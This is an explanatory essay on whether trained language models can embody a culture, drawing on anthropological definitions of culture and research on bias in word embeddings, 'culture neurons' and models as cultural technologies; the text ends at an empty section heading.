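# Can a machine learning model embody a culture? Shared meaning and values in trained systems

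## What is a culture, and what is a trained model?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The people who wrote the training text belonged to societies with their own manners, beliefs and ideas of right and wrong, and some of these appear in what the models produce. Researchers in computer science and anthropology have therefore begun to speak of models as having, carrying or lacking a culture. Whether the word fits depends on what a culture is and on how a model arrives at its answers.

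The World Values Survey, which has compared values and beliefs across countries for decades, asks respondents how important God is in their lives, on a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important). Researchers now put such questions to models as well. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) ran items from the survey, including religious ones, through ten language models, with prompts worded to steer each model towards a particular country, such as Greece or Peru. Suppose a model answers 4. A person's 4 reflects something about their life, perhaps a religious upbringing that has faded. A model has had no upbringing, so its answer must come from somewhere else. It could be a rough average of everything people have written about God, the reply a company thought suitable for a polite assistant, or an estimate of how someone from the chosen country would answer.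 It could also reflect a steady leaning that shows when the model helps to plan a funeral, or it could be an accident of wording that changes to a 7 when the question is asked in a different form.

### Five ideas of culture

Anthropology's oldest definition treats culture as an inventory. In *The Science of Culture* (1871), the English anthropologist Edward Burnett Tylor defined culture as "that complex whole which includes knowledge, belief, art, morals, law, custom" and whatever else people acquire as members of society. He compared the ethnographer to a naturalist, for whom the bow and arrow is one species and counting by tens is another. The full list is a people's culture, as a list of plants is the flora of a district. Tylor also thought that people within a nation agree enough for an observer to describe them by a general average. Every comparison of a model with a country's single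 "answer" relies on the same assumption.

Clifford Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, complained that defining culture as a "complex whole" had come to hide more than it showed. He noted that one of the better textbooks of the time defined culture in eleven ways within twenty-seven pages. Geertz took culture to be the "webs of significance" that people spin and then live in, and he illustrated this with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys contract the eyelids of their right eyes, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A camera would record the same movement for both. The second movement is a wink because a public code makes contracting the eyelids on purpose a conspiratorial signal. A third boy can use the same code to make fun of the winker, and can rehearse the joke at home before a mirror. Ryle called a report of the eyelid movement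 alone a "thin description"; a "thick" one includes which of these things the boy is doing. The 4 on the survey form is thin in this sense, because a believer being modest, an unbeliever being polite or a program filling in a form could have produced it.

Other anthropologists looked for culture in what members of a society have learned. Ward Goodenough held that a society's culture is whatever a person must know or believe "to operate in a manner acceptable to its members". Roy D'Andrade (1984), in *Cultural meaning systems*, argued that these systems not only represent the world but also direct what people do and evoke feelings in them. Pothugunta and Lalor cite D'Andrade and Roger Keesing when they define culture, in their work on language models, as a shared system of meanings, values and practices within a group. Keesing later grew wary of the noun. He had just come back from the Solomon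 Islands, where he found dreadlocks and Kung Fu videos, when he wrote in *Theories of Culture Revisited* that anthropologists slip into talking as if "a culture" were an agent that does and believes things, or a sealed and uniform unit.

In *Culture in Action* (1986), the sociologist Ann Swidler describes culture as a "tool kit" of habits, skills and styles from which people put together their ways of acting. She rejected the view that culture works by giving people their ultimate values. Her example was poor young Americans, who told survey researchers that they valued education and meant to go to college, much as middle-class youth did. If asked why he took no steps towards that life, one of them might well answer "Who, me?", because he shares the goal but lacks the know-how and the sense that such a life is open to someone like him. If Swidler is right, a survey of values can miss most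 of a culture, in people as much as in models, so a model's survey answers are weak evidence for or against its having one.

The fifth idea treats culture as information that passes from person to person. In *The Cultural Part of Cognition*, D'Andrade (1981) described a pool of learned procedures and understandings that each generation hands to the next. He guessed that a typical adult carries between several hundred thousand and several million "chunks" of it, and that a whole society holds perhaps a hundred to ten thousand times as much as any one member. He admitted that these figures were conjecture, but they illustrate that nobody has the whole of their own culture. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson later built a theory of cultural evolution on socially transmitted information, and Dan Sperber compared the spread of ideas to an epidemic.

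The definitions disagree about where culture is located. Goodenough held that a full enough set of rules would let an outsider pass for a native. Geertz was scathing about this view, arguing that a Beethoven quartet is neither its score nor anybody's knowledge of how to play it, and that knowing how to wink is not winking. The definitions agree more about what culture is like. People learn it from others, share it, find meaning in it, and treat it as normal or proper, so that departures call for comment. They also practise it, by performing it and correcting one another's performance, and pass it on. No author gives all six features equal weight. W. W. Norton's *How Has the Culture Concept Developed in Anthropology?*, a textbook treatment, finds learning, sharing and transmission already in Tylor; Geertz later emphasised meaning, and Swidler emphasised practice. A serviceable definition that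 keeps all six is that culture consists of the meanings, values and practices that members of a group learn from one another and treat as normal.

### How a model comes to give an answer

Developers first collect text such as web pages, books, news, forum threads and computer code. They remove duplicates, spam and usually some material they consider harmful or low-quality, so a good deal of selection happens before training. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

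The first stage of training is pretraining. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then shifts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that does come next in the text. Its goal is to minimize the average penalty over the whole collection, where the penalty for each token is −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens). With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Nothing in this procedure marks a sentence as true or admirable, so the model is trained to predict both sermons and attacks on sermons.

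The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. After the question about God, it may produce a number, the next question in a questionnaire, or the start of an argument on a forum. If it produces a number, such as 4, that number is only one sample from the probabilities the model computed for all possible answers.

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write example requests with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. If the examples include replies in which the assistant declines to profess a religion, the model will tend to decline too. In preference optimization, the model produces several answers to a request, people or other models rate them, and training makes the better-rated kind more likely. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning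 from human feedback, developers usually use the ratings to train a second model, which then scores answers in the raters' place. The raters' ideas of what is tactful, balanced or rude influence the model at this stage, as do the written guidelines they work under. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

After all this training, a model answers in a fairly constant character, its persona. The prompt, meaning all the text the model receives when it is used, can alter that character without changing any parameters. A model that gave a 4 may give an 8 when told to answer as a sixty-year-old woman in Athens. For each country, Pothugunta and Lalor gave six prompts to ten models and compared the sixty resulting sets of answers with those of human respondents. They also set the models' "temperature" to zero, which makes a model choose the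 most probable token every time and hides how much its answers could otherwise vary. A single number on the God question thus depends on the collected text, two or more kinds of later training, the prompt and a technical setting, and we can't tell from the number alone how much each contributed.

In a 1981 essay, D'Andrade contrasted culture with computer programs, noting that a programmer has to specify every step exactly, while children learn most of what they know by watching, trying and receiving an occasional correction. Nobody writes out the steps for a language model either, and its developers have trouble finding out what it has learned, a difficulty D'Andrade attributed to students of culture. He also thought that guidance was indispensable. Experimenters at his university had taught undergraduates the rules of the board game Gomoku and let them play many games against a program.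 The students stayed keen but won fewer than a fifth of the games, while everyone who worked in the laboratory seemed able to beat it. Pretraining somewhat resembles a child's watching, and post-training the correction, though a child watches people doing things and takes part in them, whereas a language model trains mostly on what people wrote down.

### Three readings of "embody"

A model, like a Danish pollster, can get the Athenian woman's answer right without being Greek in any way. Geertz made the same point about anthropology. An anthropologist's account of Berber life has to follow the Berbers' way of seeing things, but it is still anthropology and not part of Berber life. An outsider can know and use facts about a culture without living by them. In D'Andrade's terms, such knowledge represents a culture but need not direct anyone's conduct. Embodying a culture is different from having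 such knowledge, and the claim that a model does so has at least three versions, which draw on the six features of culture in different ways.

| Feature of culture | Model as record | Model as disposition | Model as participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | The people who left the traces had learned it | The model acquired the tendency in training | The model learns from members, who correct it |
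| Shared | A group shared what the traces preserve | The tendency matches one that a group shares | Members and model rely on the same understandings |
| Meaningful | Readers can recover the meaning | The behaviour fits the meaning, whether or not the model grasps it | The model's acts count as moves in the group's life |
| Normative | Traces of norms are enough | The model favours what the group treats as proper | Members hold the model to the norm, and it holds them |
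| Practised | Not needed | The model acts this way without a request to do so | The model performs the practice with others |
| Passed on | The record outlasts its makers | Not needed | Others learn the practice from the model |

As a record, a model stores traces of a culture the way a box of old letters does. These traces differ from facts about the culture because people produced them while living in it. A villager's letters show how people there asked for a loan or softened a refusal, even if no sentence describes the custom. Geertz valued writing because it fixes what people said, so that later readers can consult it. But he also held that artefacts get their meaning from their use in an ongoing way of life, and a record does not supply that use. The record reading is therefore the easiest for a model to satisfy. A model can also be a record of many cultures at once, including some that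 are hostile to one another.

The disposition reading concerns what a model tends to do when nobody has mentioned culture. For example, when a student whose parents oppose her choice of career asks for advice, the model might treat the decision as hers or as her family's. A consistent tendency in such cases would resemble what Swidler calls habits and styles. She quotes the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who described the sense of honour as a "cultivated disposition" that lets a man respond fittingly to challenges that no rule covers. Evidence for this reading has to come from many situations, most of them unlike a questionnaire. If a model answers 8 after being told to answer as an Athenian, that would not count, because the tendency should be present without the instruction.

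Participation requires other people. Geertz tells of Cohen, a Jewish trader in the Moroccan highlands who was robbed by raiders in 1912. Under a local trade pact he could claim several times the value of his goods, so he and an allied sheikh seized the raiders' flock, and after long talks the raiders' tribe agreed to pay five hundred sheep. The French authorities, who had abolished the pact, took him for a spy, imprisoned him and confiscated the animals. Cohen's actions counted as a lawful claim only among people who recognised the pact, and knowing the rules would not have been enough to make them one. On the participant reading, a model embodies a culture only if its words have this kind of standing in a group that answers it, relies on it and corrects it.

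Schmer-Galunder (2026) takes a similar position in *Culture in the Code*, applying Ryle's example of the wink to AI. She argues that values arise from social practice, and that developers who try to infer them from behaviour get only a thin version. Philosophers disagree about whether a program could ever wink, but how it responds to correction is easier to examine. A user who tells a chatbot that its condolences were tactless will usually get an apology and a better second attempt, and some products keep notes for later conversations. The model's parameters don't change unless the developer trains on the exchange.

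## How do shared meanings get from texts into a model?

If a model is a record of culture, traces of that culture must enter it during training, since nobody writes them in by hand. Researchers first measured such traces in word embeddings, which are far simpler than the models behind chatbots. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. Training adjusts these lists until words that people use in similar ways have similar numbers.

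### Learning words from their neighbours

A widely used embedding program, word2vec, learns by filling gaps. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster (2020), in *Machine learning as a model for cultural learning*, explain it with the fragment "obesity is ? for health", in which the program has to predict the missing word. Every word in the vocabulary starts with a random list of numbers, usually a few hundred of them. The program averages the lists of the four visible words. It then compares this average with a second list that it keeps for each word in the vocabulary, multiplying the two number by number and adding up the products. The sum is that word's score, and the scores become probabilities by the formula

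P(*w* | context) = exp(score of *w*) / Σ exp(score of *w′*),

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. If the word in the newspaper was "bad", training makes "bad" slightly more probable in this gap, as pretraining does for the next token. The program repeats this for fragment after fragment, using a shortcut that avoids computing the full sum each time.

Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar numbers. "Doctor" and "lawyer" both tend to appear near "work" and "job", so their numbers become more alike even if no sentence contains both words. The linguist J. R. Firth summarised the principle in 1957 as "you shall know a word by the company it keeps".

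The program learns the word "nurse" only from neighbouring words, not from a definition, and those words reflect habits of speech as well as the job. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) point out in *The Geometry of Culture* that each sentence that puts "nurse" near "she" or "woman" moves the word slightly towards the feminine end of the space. If a community of writers mostly pictures nurses as women, the embedding will capture that association along with those to hospitals and uniforms.

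### Measuring an association

The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them when they are drawn as arrows:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The top line multiplies each pair of matching numbers and adds up the products, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

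The Word Embedding Association Test builds on this measure. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word *w* gets a score:

*s*(*w*) = mean similarity of *w* to the words in A − mean similarity of *w* to the words in B.

The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

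*d* = (mean *s* over X − mean *s* over Y) / standard deviation of *s* over X and Y together.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the only pleasant word is "love", at (1, 0), and the only unpleasant word is "filth", at (0, 1).

| Word | Embedding | Similarity to "love" | Similarity to "filth" | Score *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
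| daisy | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| wasp | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| flea | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The flowers average 0.44 and the insects −0.44, a difference of 0.88. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.50, so *d* is about 1.76, close to the maximum of 2. The test only compares the two groups, so a large effect shows that one group's associations are less pleasant than the other's, not that they are unpleasant. For example, if both flowers scored 0.68 and both insects 0.20, *d* would reach 2, even though the insects would also be closer to "love" than to "filth".

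In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) modeled their test on psychology's Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can. People are usually quicker when flowers share a response key with pleasant words than when insects do. The researchers used the psychologists' word lists but replaced reaction times with cosine similarities between word embeddings. They took ready-made embeddings from GloVe, a program that builds them from counts of which words occur near each other, in this case in 840 billion tokens of web text.

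| Comparison | Effect size in people | Effect size in embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, with pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European-American and African-American names, with pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male and female names, with career and family words | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics and arts, with male and female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Young and old people's names, with pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.42 | 1.21 |

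The researchers reproduced every association they tested. The effects in the two columns agree in direction, but their sizes aren't comparable because one column measures variation in people's reaction times and the other measures variation among words. The researchers also had to drop some African-American names that were too rare in the web text, so they had less data on some groups from the start.

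The embeddings held facts as well as attitudes. Across 50 occupations, how close an occupation's name was to female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of its American workers who were women. The same calculation picks up a labour statistic, a harmless preference for flowers and a racial prejudice, and no one could tell from the numbers alone which was which.

The numbers also don't preserve who held which view. An earlier draft by Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, compared the measurement to an average over everyone who wrote the text, with no way to see how the writers differed. Tylor's general average of a nation has the same drawback.

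In *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post on Princeton CITP's blog, Narayanan presented the draft and summarized its conclusion as "bias is meaning". The computer scientist Hal Daumé replied that maleness may be associated with the word "doctor" without being part of its meaning. Similarity scores can't settle this dispute, because it is about what meaning is. Another reader, Harald Korneliussen, suspected that an essay attacking the link between men and programming would only strengthen that link in an embedding, since the words would still appear together. If so, the embedding preserves the connections people make but may lose whether they approved of them.

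### Lines from rich to poor

Kozlowski and colleagues, who include two sociologists, wanted to use embeddings to study culture in general, not only prejudice. Their method starts from the fact that taking the numbers for "king", subtracting those for "man" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The difference between "man" and "woman" thus works as a direction in the space, and so does the difference between "rich" and "poor".

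Suppose "rich" is at (0.8, 0.6) and "poor" is at (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting "poor" from "rich" gives (0.2, −0.2), a line that points from poor to rich. A word's place on the line is the cosine similarity between the word and the line, so "opera" at (0.96, 0.28) would score 0.48 and "rap" at (0.28, 0.96) would score −0.48. The researchers averaged the differences from several pairs for each line, such as "richest" and "poorest" or "affluence" and "poverty", because any single pair is a rough guide.

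To compare the lines with people's judgments, they asked 398 Americans, recruited online in 2016 and 2017, to rate how masculine, upper-class or white 59 items were, from 0 to 100. The items included steak, occupations, clothes, vehicles, sports, kinds of music and first names. In embeddings trained on 100 billion words of Google News, the items' positions on the gender line correlated with the average ratings at 0.88, and their positions on the race line, which runs from black to white, at 0.70. The correlations for class were lower, between 0.40 and 0.60 across four collections of text, perhaps because the respondents agreed less about class or because words such as "affluent" capture it poorly.

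Techno is the most telling case. Music historians trace its origins partly to African-American artists in Detroit, but the survey respondents rated it as rather white, and the embedding placed it there too. An embedding that stored facts about music should have placed it differently. This one matched the common association, including the mistake, which is good evidence that it recorded something shared.

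However, the match depends on the text. With embeddings trained on Google's collection of digitised books, the correlation for race dropped to 0.17. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that the technical reports and scientific works in the collection carry few everyday racial associations. They had also converted the text to lower case, which left fewer word pairs for the line. Associations also change over time. They cite earlier work in which "gay" moved over the twentieth century from near "cheerful" and "frolicsome" to near "lesbian" and "bisexual". An embedding records how particular writers used words at a particular time, even when the collection is large enough to look like the whole language.

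The three lines for gender, race and class together accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation among the Google News embeddings. No single line could account for more than 3.65%. This fits Geertz's picture of culture as a web better than it fits a short list of national traits, since a word's place depends on its relations to many others.

### From the newspaper to the reader

Arseniev-Koehler and Foster go further and treat the training of an embedding as a model of how people acquire culture. They distinguish "public culture", such as newspapers and television, from "private culture", the associations in people's heads. The link between the two is the schema, a learned pattern that lets people fill in details they haven't been given. For example, someone who hears of a severely underweight young patient seeing a therapist and a dietitian may think of anorexia and then assume, perhaps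 wrongly, that the patient is female and well off.

Researchers trained word2vec on *New York Times* articles to extract the schemas that people could learn from news about body weight. The resulting embeddings linked obesity to gender, immorality, poor health and low social class. These associations are specific to a time and place. Fatness once signalled prosperity, and in the United States the campaign against it began only around 1900. The model started from random numbers, so it must have learned the associations from the articles.

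The argument that people learn in a similar way rests partly on how word2vec is trained. It processes small pieces of text one after another, predicts what is missing and adjusts according to the size of its error. Psychologists have long described some human and animal learning this way, and there is evidence that readers constantly predict the next word. By this argument, the earlier results from GloVe are weaker evidence about people, because GloVe first compiles an enormous table of word counts and then compresses it, which no reader does. The GloVe results can show that the associations are in the text, but not how a person would learn them.

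Arseniev-Koehler and Foster also list differences between the model and human learners. People come to an article with schemas acquired over a lifetime. They weigh some features of a concept more than others, so "man" and "woman" strike them as opposites even though the two words share most of their contexts. The hidden layer in this study had 300 artificial neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The program is also corrected only against the word the journalist used, whereas a child who repeats an insult is corrected by family. The study shows that exposure to text is enough to produce the associations, without parents, classmates or doctors. It doesn't show how much of anyone's private culture comes from text. Caliskan and colleagues suggest treating exposure to text as the default explanation for inherited prejudice, and ruling it out before proposing a more complicated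 one.

### Choosing the pictures

A model can represent images and words in the same space. OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. CLIP turns each image and each piece of text into a list of numbers, and training moves an image's numbers closer to those of its own caption and further from those of other captions. A photograph of a mountain landscape therefore ends up near the words "mountain landscape". OpenAI did not disclose what the 400 million pairs contained. Meta built its own version, MetaCLIP, and published the list of 500,000 terms it had used to select a balanced set of pairs from a larger pool.

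Munn and Badri (2025), in *Culture machine*, examined this list to see what was considered worth recognising. Many of its terms are titles of Wikipedia articles. The researchers counted 1,585 entries marked as films, 1,320 as television series and only 161 as albums. More than 300 terms contain the word "history", including the histories of pizza and Facebook, but "war" and "history" occur together only once, for the Peloponnesian War. About 4,000 entries are events whose names begin with a year, most of them involving sport or violence. Software detected over 110 languages in the first 100,000 entries, though nearly two thirds were in English and many languages had only about a dozen entries. This sample may not be typical of the rest, because the researchers had sorted the file alphabetically.

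The list is an inventory of culture, like Tylor's. Munn and Badri contrast it with the space that the trained model computes, where nothing has a hard border and the Cuban missile crisis can lie near other Cold War events and not far from Cuban jazz. But the list comes first and influences which pictures the model receives. It has little room for oral tradition and personal relationships. Meta's engineers did not have to decide whether football matters more than funerals, because using Wikipedia titles had largely decided it. Munn and Badri examined the list but did not test the finished model, so their counts show that the list is selective but not how much this changes what MetaCLIP recognises.

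### Culture neurons in language models

Word2vec gives "thin" the same list of numbers whether the word appears in a fashion magazine or an article on anorexia. A large language model also starts with one list per token, but its many layers then recompute the numbers based on the surrounding text. Any cultural associations are spread across these computations, and researchers have begun to look for them in the model's neurons. A neuron is a unit in a layer and produces one number, its activation, for each token.

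Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate culture from language. They gathered 85.2 million tokens of proverbs, survey statements, fairy tales, slang and other material for six cultures, each paired with a language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. For every neuron, they measured how often its activation was above zero on each culture's texts. They turned these six rates into shares *p* that add up to 1 and computed the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which ranges from 0 for a neuron active for a single culture to about 1.79 for one equally active for all six. The 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy counted as culture neurons. The researchers then found language neurons in the same way, using Wikipedia articles, and removed them from this set. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained, which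 the researchers called "pure".

The researchers then set groups of neurons to zero and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Switching off one culture's neurons raised perplexity mainly on that culture's texts, while switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. In Llama-3.1-8b, a model from Meta, the pure neurons accounted for about 76% of the total effect. The subtraction is imperfect, however, because an encyclopedia contains little slang or verse. A neuron that responds to Danish slang could survive the subtraction and be mistaken for a neuron of Danish culture.

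Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, raise a more basic objection. Activation shows that a neuron responds to a text, not that the model uses the response. A neuron may be active whenever the word "Iran" appears and contribute nothing to answers about Iran. Most words in a text about a culture carry no cultural content anyway, and negative activations, which the entropy method ignores, can also hold information. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore scored each neuron by its estimated effect on the correct answer:

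score = *n* × ∂P/∂*n* ≈ P(answer) − P(answer with the neuron at zero),

where *n* is the neuron's activation and ∂P/∂*n* is how fast the answer's probability changes with it. With an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.05, switching the neuron off should lower the probability by about 0.10.

The researchers computed these scores on questions about food, work and sport in 16 countries. To discard neurons that merely help with multiple-choice tests, they subtracted scores from a version with only the answer options. To discard neurons that respond to country names, they wrote short passages, such as one about a student who applies for internships in two countries and takes the one that replies. Fewer than 1% of neurons passed both filters. Switching these off in Google's gemma-3-12b-it had the following results.

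| Test (score from guessing) | All neurons on | Culture neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life: education, family, holidays (25) | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 |
| Cultural knowledge of 45 countries (25) | 78.1 | 62.0 | 77.3 |
| Etiquette (33.3) | 58.5 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
| Predicting World Values Survey answers (49.9) | 64.1 | 58.5 | 64.0 |
| Recognising paraphrases (50) | 78.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

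Turning the neurons off also lowered scores on topics that hadn't been used to find them, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of the questions. But in a Llama model, the score on a test of general common sense also fell, from 76.7 to 52.0, so the neurons in that model affected more than cultural knowledge. On the survey task, turning them off lowered scores significantly more than turning off random neurons in only three of the six models, and two models scored slightly higher than before.

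Neurons selected for one country often affected questions about related countries too. Those for Mexico had the most effect on questions about Mexico, followed by Spain. But the top-scoring neuron for Iran helped with only 38% of the questions about Iran, which suggests that it holds particular pieces of knowledge rather than switching the model into an Iranian mode, as the term "culture neuron" might imply.

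The two studies also disagree about where the neurons are. Namazifard and Galke found them mostly in the upper layers, while Yamamoto and colleagues found them mostly in the lower and middle ones. When Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the entropy method on gemma-3-12b-it, they could not reproduce its findings, and switching off the neurons it selected hardly changed the test scores. They suspect that these neurons respond to patterns of wording typical of a culture, which would affect perplexity without affecting answers. The studies also disagree about whether some neurons are common to all cultures. Namazifard and Galke found none common to all six they studied, but their method tends to exclude such neurons because it looks for ones that respond to few cultures.

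### From stored associations to behaviour

All of this supports the record reading. The associations come from text that people wrote in the course of their lives, they match what other people report, and in language models they help produce answers. There is also some evidence of a disposition, though a narrow one. Caliskan and colleagues note that popular online translation systems already showed some of the biases they had measured. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a program translating a sentence about a doctor into English has to choose between them, and a stored association can determine the choice even when the user hasn't mentioned gender.

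But a model can store an association without acting on it. In the Princeton post, Narayanan advised against removing prejudices from embeddings because he thought this would damage meaning. He proposed instead controlling how or whether a system acts on them, much as people can learn not to act on their own prejudices. Chatbot developers try to do something similar in post-training. We can't tell from the neuron studies whether these efforts succeed, because the studies mostly test what a model can predict or recall. In the survey task, for instance, the model had to predict the most common answer in a named country.

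## Are models cultural technologies, like writing and print?

Some psychologists and social scientists prefer to ask what a model does among the people who use it, instead of looking for culture inside the model as studies of embeddings and neurons do. They group language models with letters, printed books and library catalogues, none of which needs a mind to let one person use what another has thought. In a blog post, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains that every technology is cultural in the weak sense that people teach it to one another, but a "cultural technology" changes how people pass things on, as writing and sound recording did. He credits the view of models as cultural technologies to the psychologist Alison Gopnik and calls it "Gopnikism".

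### Copying and finding out

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue that culture advances through imitation, which passes on existing knowledge and skills, and innovation, which adds new ones through contact with a changing world. Children copy every step of a procedure, including steps that have no effect. This keeps complicated skills intact even when nobody knows which steps matter, but a group that only copied would never learn anything new. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik argue that a language model copies on an enormous scale.

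"Culture" here means knowledge that people pass on, which is closer to D'Andrade's pool of information than to Geertz's webs of meaning. Farrell (2025), in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, describes culture as useful information about the world and contrasts this view with structuralist accounts, which treat language as a system that works without reference to the world.

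Yiu and colleagues reject calling a model "an AI", as if it were an individual agent. They accept that models can produce something new, just as a Wikipedia article contains text that none of its editors could have written alone. But they expected models to fail where the answer lies well beyond what people have already written, and they tested this with everyday objects. In one version of the task, for example, participants had to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. In the other version, participants chose the object that goes best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler. The researchers gave both versions to 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and several models.

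| Respondent | Picked the associated object when asked what goes together (%) | Picked the useful object when asked to solve the problem (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| Children | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

The results only partly fit the theory. GPT-4 scored about nine points below the children on the problems, which is less than twice the standard error of that difference. It scored 67 points higher than text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had released only a few months earlier. If learning from text could not produce this ability, it is hard to see why GPT-4, which learned mainly from text, came so close to the children. All of these models are long out of date.

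In an earlier draft, *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), Yiu and colleagues report more fully on a second test, which used an imaginary machine called a blicket detector. It lights up and plays music when someone puts the right blocks on it. Some versions respond to single blocks and others only to a combination. Four-year-olds who played freely with an on-screen version worked out which blocks mattered. The researchers then described the children's trials to language models in words, and the models did poorly on questions about how the machine worked. The unfamiliar machine and name were meant to keep anyone from relying on inherited knowledge, but some models cited the laboratory's own published papers on blicket detectors as the source of their answers. The children also had the advantage of choosing what to try next, while the models had only a transcript. The test supports the claim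 that acting on the world helps a learner, but it doesn't show how a model would do if it could run the trials itself.

### Prices, grades and cover letters

Gopnik and Shalizi then wrote a paper with the political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist James Evans, one of the researchers who had measured lines from rich to poor in embeddings. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, added markets, bureaucracies and elections to the list of comparisons. These institutions also process information by simplifying it. A baker buying flour doesn't need to know about the harvest, the price of diesel or the plans of other bakers, because the price of flour sums up their effects. A census sorts millions of households into a few categories. Such summaries are "lossy", meaning they discard detail that nobody can recover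 from the summary alone.

A model summarises far more text than anyone could read, and it lets people rework what it has summarised, for example by turning a plain argument into flowery prose. Farrell and colleagues describe someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application. The help comes from thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers during post-training, although the applicant seems to be dealing with a machine. In this account, culture is still accumulated information, but the emphasis shifts to the relations between the people who produced it and the people who use it.

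Farrell and colleagues argue that large models are not intelligent agents and that making them larger will not turn them into agents. In their view, a model has no conception of true and false, and a chatbot's personality is a storytelling device. People have long passed on information through invented characters such as Anansi and Peter Rabbit, and chatbots are the latest of these. Farrell and colleagues accept that some future artificial system could be an agent, since human brains show that this is possible.

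Summaries can also favour some people over others. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Farrell and Shalizi, gives an example from nineteenth-century Chicago. Buyers in a national market couldn't inspect every load of grain, so the trade sorted it into a few grades. The owners of grain elevators bought from farmers by grade, then blended good grain with worse until the mixture just qualified for a higher price. The farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked purely technical. The equivalent in a language model is even harder to inspect. Training aims at good predictions on average, so it gives up accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. A model will probably describe Christmas better than a festival that only a few villages keep, and it may give no sign that its description of the festival is less reliable.

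### Tradition by machine

Shalizi (2026), in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, a talk at a workshop on AI and culture, uses a narrower idea of culture. He argues that generated text is mechanised tradition, because a model can write only after learning formulas, meaning templates, genres, stock plots and other recurring patterns. People rely on formulas too. Singers of oral epics composed with stock phrases, and scientific papers keep to a fixed layout so that readers can easily find details such as which chemicals the experimenters used. People inherit most of these formulas, and following a tradition saves them from having to work everything out themselves.

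Shalizi borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun. Intelligence belongs to individuals and dies with them, while "intellect" is the stock of signs, habits and methods that a community keeps. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned to use it. Shalizi thinks models give access to intellect but have no original, problem-solving intelligence. In his 2025 post he went further and denied that they have beliefs, desires or intentions, or even a goal in the way a thermostat has one. He wrote that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent.

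This idea of culture resembles Swidler's tool kit, since formulas are ways of doing things, and it fits what language models are good at. It is less clear that having a tradition's formulas amounts to having the tradition. A model can write a well-formed eulogy, but a eulogy is also part of a particular family's mourning, which the form doesn't include. Shalizi grants that models may have only the outward forms of traditions, without their human significance, but adds that some traditions may consist of little more than those forms.

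People usually absorb a tradition by practising it. Apprentices wash bottles and stretch canvases, and students write essays that nobody needs, because doing the work teaches them the form. Someone who gets the essay from a model misses that practice. Human groups also forget parts of their traditions, because there is always too much to hand on and each generation keeps what still seems relevant. A model, however, can reproduce formulas that no living group has chosen to keep. Shalizi's slide gives the consequences for transmission as a row of question marks and exclamation marks.

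### Three places for machines in cultural change

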